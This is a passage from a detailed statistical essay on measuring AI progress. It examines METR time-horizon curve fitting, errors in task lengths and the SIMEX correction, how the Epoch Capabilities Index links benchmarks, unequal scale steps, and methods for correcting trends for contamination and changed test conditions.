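Even without the penalty, the curve can be too flat, because strong models occasionally fail tasks that take a person a few minutes. A logistic curve implies that such failures almost never happen, since it approaches 100% very quickly as tasks get shorter.

The fitting method penalizes confident errors heavily. It scores a curve by adding up the logarithms of the probabilities the curve assigned to the actual outcomes. If a model fails a task where the curve gave it a 99.9% chance of success, the score drops by 6.9, compared with 2.3 if the chance was 90%. A few failures on easy tasks are therefore enough to produce a flatter curve, which puts a strong model's halfway point further out.

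Barry demonstrated the effect by altering the data for Claude Opus 4.6 so that every attempt at a task shorter than 15 minutes counted as a success. The altered results were strictly better than the real ones, but the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The 80% horizon, METR's stricter measure, almost doubled to just over 2 hours. The 50% horizon fell substantially only for this model, probably because its horizon was closest to the length of the longest tasks in the suite.

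This also means a faulty task can have opposite effects on two kinds of test. If the marking program for a five-minute task rejects correct answers, the task lowers every model's percentage score, but in METR's analysis it can raise the 50% horizon of a model that passes nearly everything else.

### Other curves for the same results

Barry then tried about a dozen other ways of relating success to task length. One multiplied every predicted chance of success by 0.995, so that a rare failure on an easy task would be less surprising. Others used curves that approach 100% more slowly, or measured the fit by squared errors, which penalise confident mistakes less. A few averaged the success rates on tasks of similar length instead of fitting a formula.

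Most of the alternatives lowered recent models' 50% horizons, by up to 35%, and many raised the 80% horizons, by up to 100%. The changes were generally largest for Claude Opus 4.6. If METR had used one of the lower curves throughout, its newest estimates would have dropped more than its older ones.

Barry compared the curves by leaving out one family of tasks at a time, fitting each curve to the rest and checking how well it predicted the missing results. A logistic curve with the same *β* for all models predicted them best. It gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 8.4 hours instead of 12, because the shared *β* of about 0.84 is steeper than the model's own.

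Nguyen and Fithian confirmed that sharing one *β* improves predictions. The shared version did better than METR's on 11 of 12 measures. They also allowed difficulty to rise unevenly with task length, but this barely changed the strongest models' curves.

Better predictions are a good but inconclusive reason to prefer 8.4 hours to 12. The comparison pools many models and mostly short tasks, so it mainly tests how well a curve fits where there is plenty of data. If the newest models are less consistent than older ones, failing some easy tasks and solving some very long ones, a shared *β* would understate their 50% horizons.

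*(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026) argues that the 80% horizons are wrong by far more, with METR's figures about ten times too high, because tasks of equal length vary widely in difficulty. In this account, hard tasks lower the horizon more than easy ones raise it. Barry's alternatives, by contrast, mostly raise the 80% figure.

Nguyen and Fithian's results make a tenfold error implausible, at least if an 80% horizon has its usual meaning of success on 80% of attempts across the full mix of tasks of that length. One of their statistical models allows for varying difficulty, and its curves for the strongest AI models nearly match those from the simpler statistical models. Moss himself describes the error as a shift in level that would change forecasts by no more than about a year.

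### Errors in the task lengths

All of these curves treat the length of each task as known, but the lengths are estimates. If people have completed a task under timed conditions, METR uses the geometric mean of their successful times; otherwise, a researcher estimates the length, sometimes with an expert's help. Nguyen and Fithian report that timed attempts were missing or unusable for 29% of all tasks. Among the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, METR had human times for only 5.

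Barry measured the errors in task lengths using tasks with several successful attempts and tasks with both an estimate and a timed attempt. About 80% of single attempts were within a factor of three of the true length, and averaging several attempts reduces the error. About 80% of researchers' estimates were within a factor of four, so a task estimated at 12 hours could easily take 3 hours or 48.

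*Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* reports, for example, that METR's data listed the easy version of the contributor's task at 18 hours and the hard version at 10.

Even if estimates of task length are as likely to be too high as too low, the longest estimates will mostly be too high. Suppose a suite has 30 tasks that really take 8 hours and three that really take 32. If one estimate in ten is at least four times too high, three of the 8-hour tasks will be listed at 32 hours or more. At least half of the tasks listed at 32 hours or more will then really take 8 hours.

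If 8-hour tasks are mislabelled as 32-hour tasks, a strong model that passes them gets credit for 32 hours of work. An old model fails them even though they take only 8 hours, so the error hardly affects its time horizon. Random errors in task lengths can therefore produce an artefact that grows with release date.

Another error leads to underestimates instead. When METR measures how long a task takes people, it counts only successful attempts, and people are less likely to finish long ones. The task contributor points out that a task that takes people 1 to 10 hours and one that takes them 1 to 100 hours could end up with about the same measured time. ErnestScribbler found that horizons rose after allowing for failed attempts, which suggests that this error matters. But it affects only tasks with timed attempts, and most of the longest tasks have none, so it probably doesn't cancel the overestimates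 for the strongest models.

Capping every task at 8 hours is a simple way to limit the overestimates. Barry chose this value because he thinks several tasks do take at least that long. The cap lowered recent models' 50% horizons by 10–15% and older models' horizons by less. Some horizons stayed above 8 hours, which suggests that a few tasks with wildly exaggerated lengths are not the only reason for the high estimates. But the cap can't correct overestimates below 8 hours, such as a 2-hour task that METR lists at 6 hours.

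### Adding noise in order to remove it

Nobody can remove the errors from the task lengths without knowing the true values. But an analyst can add more errors, see what happens to the result and work backwards. This method is called *SIMEX*, short for "simulate and extrapolate". Barry applied it in three steps:

1. He made 200 copies of the data for each of several amounts of extra noise, multiplying the task lengths by random factors. The factors varied more for researchers' estimates than for averages of timed attempts.
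2. He recalculated the time horizon for each copy and fitted a curve relating the horizon to λ, the amount of extra noise. At λ = 1, the extra noise is as large as the noise already in the data.
3. He extended that curve back to λ = −1, where the extra noise would cancel the original noise.

The curve has the form e^(*b*λ), where *b* is a fitted constant. If adding the same amount of noise again multiplies the horizon by 1.56, removing the original noise should divide it by 1.56, a fall of 36%.

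That result is for Claude Opus 4.6 with METR's usual curve. The 50% estimates for models released before Claude Opus 4.5 hardly changed, as expected if the noise matters mainly near the end of the suite. The next table gives the results for four kinds of curve. The starting values for all but the first are calculated from the percentages Barry reports.

| Curve | Horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 before (hours) | After SIMEX (hours) | Change |
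|---|---|---|---|
| METR's logistic curve | 12.0 | 7.6 | −36% |
| Logistic, at most 99.5% success | 11.2 | 7.1 | −37% |
| Logistic, same *β* for all models | 8.4 | 7.9 | −6% |
| Weibull, borrowed from survival statistics | 11.2 | 6.8 | −39% |

The four estimates range from 8.4 to 12 hours before correcting for noise, and from 6.8 to 7.9 hours afterwards. The shared *β* had already lowered the horizon, and correcting for noise then made little further difference. The two corrections seem largely to remove the same error, so subtracting 30% for the choice of curve and another 36% for the noise would be a mistake.

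A fall from 12 hours to 7.6 hours is 0.65 of a doubling, or just under three months of progress. But the agreement between the four curves makes this result look more certain than it is, because they all assume the same size and form of noise, and SIMEX always extrapolates beyond the data.

When the added noise was about as large as the noise already in the data, the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 stayed the same in some copies and rose by 150% in others. Barry can't rule out any reduction between 0% and 60% for the leading models. One of the methods without a formula sometimes gave no corrected horizon, because the added noise produced a curve that never fell to 50%.

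The corrected values are still within METR's published interval for Claude Opus 4.6, which runs from 5 to 66 hours. Most results in the note are too, including those from the private tasks alone, which drop to between 5.2 and 5.6 hours after SIMEX. Barry considers the choice of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than the analysis, and the published interval already includes the uncertainty from task choice.

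METR calculates its interval as if the task lengths were exact. ErnestScribbler found that allowing for uncertainty in the human times widens the intervals by 14%. The interval also doesn't show that most plausible corrections would lower the estimate. For Claude Opus 4.6, 8 hours is a better single estimate of the time horizon than 12.

### What longer tasks can fix

More long tasks would reduce much of this uncertainty. When METR enlarged its suite in January 2026, the upper end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. The extra tasks gave the model more chances to fail, and failures limit how high the estimate can go.

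Timing people on such tasks is expensive. METR pays at least $50 an hour, so Lee calculates that one attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. He also doubts that many experienced programmers would take weeks away from their jobs to do one. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's November update added tasks with estimated human times far longer than those in the original suite.

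Longer tasks extend the suite further beyond what current models can do, so flat curves and single tasks should distort the results less. But if METR relies on researchers' estimates of how long the new tasks take, with errors like those Barry measured, the estimates for the longest tasks will again tend to be too high. The bias would return when models begin to solve those tasks.

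## Does a step of progress mean the same thing at different dates?

A chart of AI progress is easy to read if a step of a given height always means the same improvement. This is hard to achieve because no single test suits both weak and strong models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gives two examples. GPT-2 and its predecessor would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, although GPT-2 was much better. OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3 would both get nearly everything right on Winogrande, a test of common sense. Epoch AI finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, so a longer trend has to join easy old tests to hard new ones, and its slope depends partly on how the analyst joins them.

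### How the ECI puts different tests on one scale

The ECI's designers assume that one number, *C*, describes a model's capability. Each benchmark has a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*, and the expected score is

score = σ(*α* × (*C* − *D*)),

where σ is the S-shaped function that METR also uses for time horizons. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The slope determines how quickly scores rise around that point. A program searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that together best reproduce the actual scores. The 2025 version used 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all the possible combinations.

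Epoch AI's *Methodology* shows how much slopes can differ. ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, both have a difficulty of 145.4 points. But a model needs about 13 more ECI points to climb from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI, and about 35 on WeirdML. At the recent rate of 14 points a year, that climb takes 11 months on ARC-AGI and two and a half years on WeirdML, so AI progress would look much faster to someone who followed only ARC-AGI.

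The calculation does not use release dates, so it does not force capability to rise in a straight line over time. The size of each step still depends on the assumed S-curve and on how well the tests overlap.

### Linking two tests

Suppose three models come out a year apart. The first took only an old test, the second took both the old test and a new one, and the third took only the new one. To fix the units, we can give the old test a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

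| Model | Old test | New test | Capability if the new test's slope is 1 | Capability if the new test's slope is 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50% | – | 0 | 0 |
| Second | 88% | 12% | 2 | 2 |
| Third | – | 50% | 4 | 3 |

On the old test, the first model scored 50%, which places it at 0, and the second scored 88%, which places it at 2. The second model scored only 12% on the new test. If that test also has a slope of 1, its difficulty must be 4, and the third model, which scored 50% on it, must also be at 4. Because the second model took both tests, we can compare the first and third models even though they took different tests, and progress looks steady at 2 units a year.

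But this result depends on an assumed slope for the new test. If the slope is 2, the same scores put the third model at 3, and progress seems to have halved in the second year. Finding the slope requires another model with scores on both tests. The third model could take the old test, but that test is nearly saturated. The model would score 98% if its capability is 4 and 95% if it is 3, and a few wrong answer keys could easily hide that difference.

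Epoch AI has far more models to link its tests. It leaves out models with too few useful results, and its current index requires at least four scores between 10% and 90%. Epoch AI's *Overview* gives the number of benchmarks as 41.

The links are weakest at the two ends of the scale. Few models do well on the newest tests, so most scores lie on the flat bottom of the S-curve, and the *Rosetta Stone* team thinks the index somewhat overestimates these tests' difficulty. At the other end, the team had so few results from before 2023 that it left them out of its main analysis. In that analysis, it estimated a rise of 0.55 units a year on the paper's original scale, about the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Including the earlier results lowered the estimate to 0.42 units a year.

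In the longer series, the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 was 0.6 units and the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was 1.0, although many people had found the first more impressive. The team suggests that the scores of early models may be unreliable. It also points out that OpenAI released more notable models between GPT-4 and GPT-5, which may have made the total change less noticeable.

To find out how much the choice of benchmarks matters, the team refitted the index 100 times, each time leaving out a random share of them. The median rate was 0.54 units a year, and 95% of the results lay between 0.43 and 0.64, so the choice of benchmarks can change the estimated rate by about a fifth in either direction. This check can't reveal a bias shared by the whole collection, because every sample comes from it.

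### When newer tests measure something else

A single capability number works well if a model that improves at one skill improves equally at the others. The ECI predicts most benchmark scores fairly well, with some clear exceptions. Claude models did better than it predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, a test that uses images, while Google's Gemini models tended to do the reverse. The team cites an analysis by Greg Burnham of Epoch AI, which found that two numbers explain most of the variation in scores. The first is roughly the ECI. The second, which Burnham called "Claudiness", is high for models that are good at coding but poor at vision and mathematics.

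A change in the mix of skills that tests measure can change the measured trend. Suppose models improve by 10 points a year at coding and 2 points a year at understanding images. Tests that weigh the two skills equally show progress of 6 points a year. If test makers then switch entirely to coding, measured progress rises to 10 points a year, although the models are improving at the same rates as before. A switch towards images would make progress seem to slow.

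Lewis (2026) reports in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* that the tests in the ECI have changed in this way. Many of those released since 2024 concern mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which reasoning models do best. Lewis also found that their slopes are on average about 1.5 times as steep as those of earlier tests, and suggests that the change of tests may explain part of the rise in the ECI's rate of progress in 2024.

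This is good evidence that the tests have changed, but weak evidence that the index fails to correct for the change. Lewis concedes that the index may have correctly accounted for the newer tests' steeper slopes. Older tests may also have shallow slopes simply because most models in the data score near the top of them. Splitting the benchmarks at 2024 was arbitrary, and Lewis had to look up some of the release dates.

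Test makers also choose questions because current models fail them, which can distort the link between tests. In the example of three models, suppose the new test has a true difficulty of 3 and a slope of 1. The second model should score 27%, but it scores 12% because the test makers removed many questions it could answer. The estimated difficulty is therefore 4. The third model has a true capability of 3 but appears at 4 on the index, so progress looks steady when it actually halved.

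Real filtering may have a smaller effect, because some of the questions it keeps are harder for every model. Still, the 2025 index included HellaSwag, whose makers had filtered it this way. Epoch AI's benchmark collection also favours tests that models have not yet saturated, so it tends to include tests on which the models of the time do badly.

*Rosetta Stone* looked for another distortion, caused by developers targeting well-known tests. It split benchmarks from 2024 or later into those with a score published by a leading developer and those without one. Models' capabilities were estimated to be 0.12 units higher on the first group, equivalent to two to three months of progress, but the difference is small enough to be due to chance. The comparison doesn't test for filtering or a change in the mix of skills, since both groups may share those problems.

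### When an extra minute adds no difficulty

METR's time horizons place all tasks on one scale, the time humans take to complete them, so overlapping models aren't needed to link easy tasks to hard ones. This requires human time to be a consistent guide to how hard a task is for AI. When fitting its curve, METR assumes that every doubling of a task's length adds the same amount of difficulty.

Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption on METR's 228 tasks with results from 26 models. They estimated how hard each task was for AI from which models passed it, then fitted a curve, which didn't have to be a straight line, relating this difficulty to how long the task takes humans. The curve rises in a nearly straight line except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it is almost flat, so a half-hour task is hardly more difficult for an AI model than a two-minute one. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute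 time horizon therefore takes much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although each is a tenfold increase.

Suppose, for example, that 30-minute tasks are 0.25 units harder than 3-minute tasks, 5-hour tasks are 2 units harder than 30-minute tasks, and models gain 1 unit of ability a year. The time horizon would grow tenfold in three months, then take two years to grow tenfold again. Progress measured by the time horizon's growth rate would appear to slow sharply, even though the models' ability rose at a constant rate.

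The leading models crossed the flat range fairly recently. METR's revised time horizon estimate is 3.5 minutes for the first GPT-4, released in March 2023, and an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. Nguyen and Fithian examined six models with time horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. These models' success rates level off across the flat range, where METR's curve predicts a steady fall. Accounting for this moved some of the six horizons outside METR's 95% confidence intervals.

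METR's chart still shows ability well. Nguyen and Fithian also plotted each model's ability directly, without converting it to minutes. Once rescaled, these abilities were almost identical to METR's published time horizons, and closer to them than Nguyen and Fithian's own horizons were. By treating difficulty as a straight line, METR seems to have measured general ability on its tasks rather well but given slightly wrong times to models in the flat range. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that time horizons have grown exponentially overall.

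The good match between human time and difficulty may not extend to other work. Nguyen and Fithian note that human time predicted AI success poorly when METR tried the method on video-understanding tasks, and that another team found the same across a broad range of economically useful tasks. Even within software, difficulty may not keep rising at the same rate beyond the longest of the 228 tasks, which take people about 30 hours. It could flatten again for a stretch, or rise steeply.

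### Can any scale have equal steps?

Lewis argues that the problem extends beyond one flat stretch in one set of tasks, because no measure of AI capability has equal steps. On a thermometer, the step from 20 to 30 degrees is as large as the step from 30 to 40. Without equal steps, in Lewis's view, a measure can't show how fast capability is rising. Some months earlier, *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* (Lizka, 2026) warned that slopes and apparent speed-ups mean little unless scores have natural units, and that most scores don't have them.

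If one pupil scores 6 out of 10 on a mathematics test and another scores 4, the first is probably better at mathematics. But the scores don't show that the first pupil is 50% better, or that a rise from 4 to 6 is the same improvement as a rise from 6 to 8. A test can rank people correctly without measuring how far apart they are, and calculating the speed of progress requires those distances.

In the ECI, the distances come from the S-curve. With a slope of 1, a rise from 27% to 50% counts as 1 unit, and a rise from 50% to 88% counts as 2. A different curve would give different distances. *Rosetta Stone* also tried a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, which fitted the scores as well as the S-curve did, explaining 86.8% of the variation compared with 86.4%.

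Lewis considers the choice of curve a minor problem, because any reasonable one would leave the broad picture much the same. The larger problem is that the index uses the same shape of curve for every benchmark. This fixes how a rise from 88% to 95% compares with a rise from 22% to 37%, and there is no obvious reason why that comparison should be the same for common-sense questions as for programming. Without assuming a shared shape, the scores determine only the order of the models. If the true shape differs between old and new tests, the index could make a steady rise in capability look like an acceleration or slowdown.

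Time horizons have a natural unit, but Lewis doubts that their steps are equal either. On METR's tasks, a model's time horizon roughly doubles with each extra 6 percentage points of tasks it passes. The same results therefore look like steady progress when plotted as percentages and exponential progress when plotted in minutes. Lewis suggests that the time people need may itself grow exponentially as tasks get harder for them. If so, the exponential growth in time horizons reflects this pattern in human completion times as much as it reflects progress in AI.

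Claude Opus 4.5 has a time horizon of 293 minutes, and its successor, Claude Opus 4.6, has one of 719 minutes. If each minute counted as an equal amount of capability, the 426-minute step between them would be larger than all AI progress up to Opus 4.5. A logarithmic axis avoids this odd result, but choosing one assumes that each doubling is an equal step.

One reader commented that basically everyone who works on these measures agrees with Lewis. Another pointed out that even temperature is less simple than it looks, because a chemist and a physicist could each defend a different scale. This reader recommended asking and directly testing narrower questions, such as how likely a model is to complete a problem that takes a skilled person a week.

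A third reader thought that the ECI and time horizons express the same thing in different units, so steady growth in one is exponential growth in the other. The *Rosetta Stone* data largely support this. A formula that converts capability into time horizons explains 85% of the variation on a logarithmic scale, and each extra unit of capability multiplies the horizon by about 40. At the paper's rate of 0.55 units a year, the horizon would therefore double about every four months. The ECI's straight line and METR's steep curve are consistent with each other, but we can't tell from this which measure, if either, has equal steps.

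Lewis considers economic measures the least bad summary of progress because people care about them directly. A commenter agreed that revenue is a good measure, but added that if its current trend continued, Anthropic's revenue would equal the rest of the world's output in about three years. Extending a trend can therefore be unsafe even when the measure has a natural unit that makes it easier to interpret.

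Lewis's argument is strong against claims such as "AI improved twice as much this year as last year". It is weaker against predictions in a measure's own units. A forecaster can predict when models will complete half of all week-long software tasks without assuming that each doubling is an equal step in capability, as long as the tasks are comparable from one year to the next.

### What changed in Time Horizon 1.1

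METR changed many of its tasks in January 2026 with *Time Horizon 1.1*, the revision that cut the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53 of those it kept. Of the changed tasks, 27 got a new definition, 13 got a new estimate of how long humans take, and 13 got both. That left 102 of the 228 tasks in the new suite unchanged. The added tasks all came from HCAST, METR's own collection of software tasks, and had passed its quality checks too late for the first version.

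METR also replaced Vivaria, the testing software it had built in 2023, with Inspect, which the UK AI Security Institute develops. To separate the effects of the two changes, METR tested three models on both sets of tasks with both programs. The table gives the models' time horizons in minutes.

| Model | Old tasks, Vivaria | Old tasks, Inspect | New tasks, Vivaria | New tasks, Inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
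| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 6 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 56 | 57 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | 116 | 119 |

The choice of software made almost no difference on the new tasks, but on the old ones GPT-4o and o3 succeeded significantly more often with Vivaria, perhaps because its scaffold suited them. Whichever software METR used, the new tasks lowered the estimate for GPT-4o, the oldest of the three models, and raised it for o3, the newest, a pattern that makes a trend steeper.

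METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models. It left out models that were no longer available, some that had been far behind the best models when they came out, and GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which would have needed a substantially different scaffold. The old trend included 17 record-setting models and the new one 11, but the choice of models seems to explain little of the change in slope. Seven models, from the first GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5, have published estimates from both versions. A straight line through their old estimates gives a doubling time of about 174 days, and one through their new estimates gives about 138. That is a fall of 21%, the same as in METR's own figures.

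For models released since 2024, METR's estimate of the doubling time fell from 109 days to 89. Both versions of the estimate show time horizons growing faster since 2024 than over the whole period since 2023, but the growth rates differ by about a fifth.

The new doubling time since 2023 lies within the old confidence interval, but this is only limited reassurance because the two suites share many tasks. METR calculated the interval to show how much the result might vary with an entirely new set of tasks, so the two results should differ by less than that. METR says it had no rigid rule for selecting tasks, and that the revision showed how important it is to define which tasks the suite should represent.

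The unchanged estimate of 196 days for the period since 2019 still uses the old results for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. If the new tasks would have lowered those results as much as they lowered those for early versions of GPT-4, 196 days is too long.

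## How can a trend be corrected for artefacts that grow over time?

An analyst who knows how strongly an artefact affects each model can include that strength as a covariate in the trend regression. This often fails because an artefact that distorts the slope rises or falls with release date, which makes its effect hard to separate from the effect of release date. Analysts can avoid this problem by collecting different data, such as new results for old models or separate results on tasks that could not have leaked.

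### Adding the artefact to the regression

Suppose an analyst is worried about leaked questions and knows what share of a test's questions was in each model's training data. If we call that share the model's exposure, the regression is

score = *a* + *b* × date + *c* × exposure + noise.

Here *b* is the yearly rise in score among models with equal exposure, which is the corrected speed of progress, and *c* is the effect of exposure on the score. An ordinary trend line leaves out the exposure term, so its slope mixes the two effects.

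The regression can separate *b* from *c* only if some models have more or less exposure than would be predicted from their release dates. Suppose five models come out six months apart and score 20%, 25%, 30%, 35% and 40%, while their exposure rises from 0% to 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%. Capability may have raised the scores by 10 points a year, with leaks adding nothing. Or capability may have stayed constant while each extra percentage point of exposure added half a point to the score. Any values for which *b* + 20*c* = 10 fit the data perfectly, because date and exposure are perfectly correlated. Adding more models that follow the same pattern would not help.

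If the correlation *r* is below 1, the regression does give an answer, but a less precise one. For *n* models,

variance of the estimated *b* = noise variance / (*n* × Var(date) × (1 − *r*²)).

| Correlation between date and exposure | Variance of the estimated slope, compared with no correlation | Margin of error, compared with no correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.3 times | 1.2 times |
| 0.9 | 5.3 times | 2.3 times |
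| 0.99 | 50 times | 7.1 times |
| 1 | No estimate | No estimate |

If release date and the artefact have a correlation of 0.9, the analyst needs 5.3 times as many models to get the same precision as with no correlation. Suppose the uncorrected trend is 10 points a year, with a margin of error of 2, and the correction lowers it to 8. If the noise stays the same, the margin of error grows to about 4.6, so the true trend could be from 3.4 to 12.6 points a year. That range includes the uncorrected estimate of 10, so the analyst can't show that the correction was needed.

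This kind of overlap between covariates, called *collinearity*, is common in benchmark data. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) describes an attempt to compare models that could have trained on a benchmark with models whose knowledge cutoff came before its release. For 9 of the 11 benchmarks, none of the 12 models was old enough to serve as an unexposed comparison. The estimated effect of exposure was stable only when the researchers used a benchmark from the middle of the range of cutoffs, so that exposed and unexposed models overlapped in ability. That estimate was 7.1 standard errors above zero.

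Error in the covariate also weakens the correction. A search for exact wording, for example, misses paraphrases, so recorded exposure is only approximate. If random error makes up a tenth of the variation in recorded exposure, and true exposure has a correlation of 0.5 with release date, the regression removes 87% of the artefact from the slope. At a correlation of 0.9, it removes only 63%, because most of the real variation in exposure then coincides with release date and error makes up a larger share of the variation that the regression can use. An analyst who knew the size of the error could try to correct for it with a method such as SIMEX, but few developers publish enough about their training data for that.

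### When the covariate is part of the progress

A regression can also overcorrect if the covariate is one of the ways models improved. Suppose programming scores rise by 10 points a year. Training on more code accounts for 6 of those points, 5 because the models become better programmers and 1 because the extra code contains leaked test questions. An analyst who can't measure the leaks directly might use the amount of code as a stand-in for them. The corrected slope would then be 4 points a year, although the true rate of progress is 9.

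An analyst can't detect this mistake from the scores alone, because they would be the same if the extra code had contributed only leaks, in which case 4 would be the right answer. The analyst has to know how the covariate affects the score.

Adjusting for covariates that describe the test is less likely to remove real progress than adjusting for covariates that describe the model. The choice of scaffold, or whether a score came from the developer or an independent tester, has no effect on what a model has learned. Adjusting for the number of tokens a model writes is riskier because it would remove much of the gain from reasoning models, whose ability to use those tokens is itself an advance.

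Analysts sometimes deliberately hold a cause of progress fixed. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compared models at equal training compute to measure what newer models had gained from everything else. The newer models' 7-point lead on MMLU is therefore smaller than the total progress since the older models, which includes the gains from larger training runs. Giving every model the same practice before a test can also understate total progress.

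### Testing old models again

Rerunning models corrects for changes in test conditions more reliably than a regression does. Testers can run old and new models on the same tasks, with the same software and adequate budgets, so that conditions no longer differ by release date. If they can't rerun every model, they can run a few under both the old and new conditions and adjust the remaining scores by the average change.

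That shortcut needs several models, because a change of conditions may affect each one differently. When METR moved its original tasks to new testing software, it ran five models on both systems.

| Model | Change in time horizon with the new software |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −35% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | +5% |
| o3 | −17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +34% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −7% |

Averaged on a logarithmic scale, the estimates fell by about 6%. Correcting all the old estimates based on a rerun of GPT-4o alone would have cut them by a third, while using Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone would have raised them by a third. Much of the difference between models may be noise, which is another reason to rerun more than one or two.

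Old models also become unavailable, as some did before METR's January 2026 revision. METR ran two others, o1-preview and an early version of GPT-4, on the new tasks before OpenAI withdrew the models, although it used the old software. Testers who plan to change a benchmark can likewise run old models on the new tasks while those models are still available.

Rerunning old models does not correct for contamination. It doesn't change what they were trained on, so newer models may still have seen more of the test. Current software may also suit current models best, but a special set-up for GPT-2 or GPT-3 would have reintroduced the difference in conditions that the rerun was meant to remove.

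### Keeping some tasks private

Correcting for leaked tasks requires a comparison with tasks that the models cannot have seen. *GIM* (2026) presents a partly private test whose tasks each combine several kinds of thinking. The researchers estimated the ability of 47 model configurations separately on the public and the private tasks. The two sets of estimates correlated at about 0.97 and typically differed by well under one standard error. No model stood out as much better on the public tasks.

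These results make a large leak into any model's training data unlikely. If leaks had grown with release date, the newer models should have done noticeably better on the public tasks than on the private ones. Training on similar material is harder to rule out, because it can raise scores on both kinds of task.

The comparison works only if the private tasks resemble the public ones. METR's private tasks, for example, include much less of the optimisation work that suited Claude Opus 4.6. Keeping tasks private also prevents outsiders from checking them for wrong answer keys or faulty marking programs.

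### Comparing gains on exposed and unexposed tasks

A test with both exposed and unexposed tasks can also show whether an artefact is growing. The analyst measures how much newer models improve on older ones in each group of tasks:

growth of the artefact = gain on exposed tasks − gain on unexposed tasks.

Every model attempts both groups of questions, so anything that raises its scores equally on both cancels out. This solves the collinearity problem because the comparison no longer requires old models with high exposure or new ones with low exposure. The cutoff test also compares two groups of questions, but it usually measures the gap within one model, whereas this method tests whether the gap changes from one generation to the next. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* describes a related check that compares whole benchmarks to see whether scores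 shift after one of them becomes public.

All such comparisons assume that, without the artefact, newer models would have gained equally on both groups. This assumption can fail if one group is closer to saturation or if the groups require different skills.

In *OpenGameEval*, Turkel, Sun and colleagues (2026) applied the method to a programming test set in Roblox, a platform where people build and play games. A model works inside the Roblox editor on a request such as switching on every light in a school. Automatic checks then inspect the edited game, play it, or both. Between May and July 2026, the team gave 13 models 16 attempts at each of 84 core tasks, which it had released in two batches.

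| | October 2025 batch | April 2026 batch |
|---|---|---|
| Number of tasks | 46 | 38 |
| Requests and checks | Public since October 2025 | Public since April 2026 |
| Solutions | Withheld | Public |

The batches differ in difficulty, so a model's raw scores on them can't reveal a leak. The team therefore subtracted each model's success rate on the April tasks from its rate on the October tasks and measured how this gap changed between an older and a newer model of the same family.

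Suppose an older model solves 42% of the October tasks and 48% of the April tasks, while its successor solves 47% and 56%. The October score minus the April score falls from −6 points to −9. The newer model has gained 3 points more on the April tasks, whose solutions are public, as it would if those solutions had leaked.

The team made nine such comparisons and averaged them within each model family.

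| Family | Average change in the gap (points) |
|---|---|
| GPT | +2.9 |
| Claude | +0.7 |
| GLM | −1.6 |
| Gemini | −5.8 |
| Average of the four families | −1.0 |

The 95% confidence interval for the average runs from −6.9 to +5.0 points. Two families gained more on one batch and two gained more on the other, so there is no consistent sign that leaks helped newer models more than older ones.

The interval makes a difference of 10 points in either direction unlikely. Other researchers produced a gain of about that size by deliberately training models on leaked questions. Smaller effects remain possible. If leaked solutions had raised the newer models' scores by 6.9 points on the April tasks but not on the October tasks, their overall score would have risen by 3.1 points. The newer Claude, GPT and GLM models scored about 6 points higher overall than their predecessors, so such a leak could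 account for about half of their improvement.

The interval is this wide because the team treated the four families, rather than the nine pairs, as independent pieces of evidence. This was sensible, since models from one developer share training data and methods, but it leaves only four data points, and their average has a standard error of 1.9 points. By the rule of thumb in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, an effect has to be 2.8 standard errors, or 5.2 points, to give an 80% chance of detecting it. The real threshold is higher because there are so few families.

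Both batches were also exposed to some degree. The October tasks had been public for six months longer, while the April tasks came with solutions. If newer models benefited from both kinds of exposure, the two effects would push the gap in opposite directions and could cancel. Developers had little time to use the April solutions, because testing ended at most about three and a half months after the solutions were released. Later models could benefit more from them.

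Turkel and colleagues point out that the method cannot detect contamination that both generations share. If the contamination were equal in size, it would not affect the slope between them, but it would affect a longer trend that includes models from before the leak.

The assumption of equal gains is also doubtful here. The Claude, GPT and GLM families each improved by about 6 points, but on different kinds of task. Some tasks require writing scripts, and others only require changing the game scene. If the two batches contain these kinds in different proportions, a real improvement could look like a leak or hide one. This could explain Gemini's change of −5.8 points.

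Leaks can also raise scores on unexposed tasks, which makes the method underestimate the artefact. For *Gaperon* (2025), a set of English and French language models, researchers deliberately added benchmark questions to the last stage of one model's training. Its scores also rose on some benchmarks they had left out, by up to 17 points on CareQA, a test of healthcare knowledge. If a leak adds 10 points on exposed tasks and 4 on unexposed ones, the difference between them is only 6 points, although the leak raised exposed scores by 10.

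### How large would the artefact have to be?

Even when nobody can measure an artefact, an analyst can calculate how large it would have to be to remove a finding. This is called *bounding*. If that size is implausible, the artefact alone does not explain the finding.

Thomas Kwa argues in a January 2026 note for METR that the long-run doubling time would hardly change even if the errors in human times were related to task length. His reason is that task lengths in the original study span a factor of roughly 10,000, from a few seconds to many hours.

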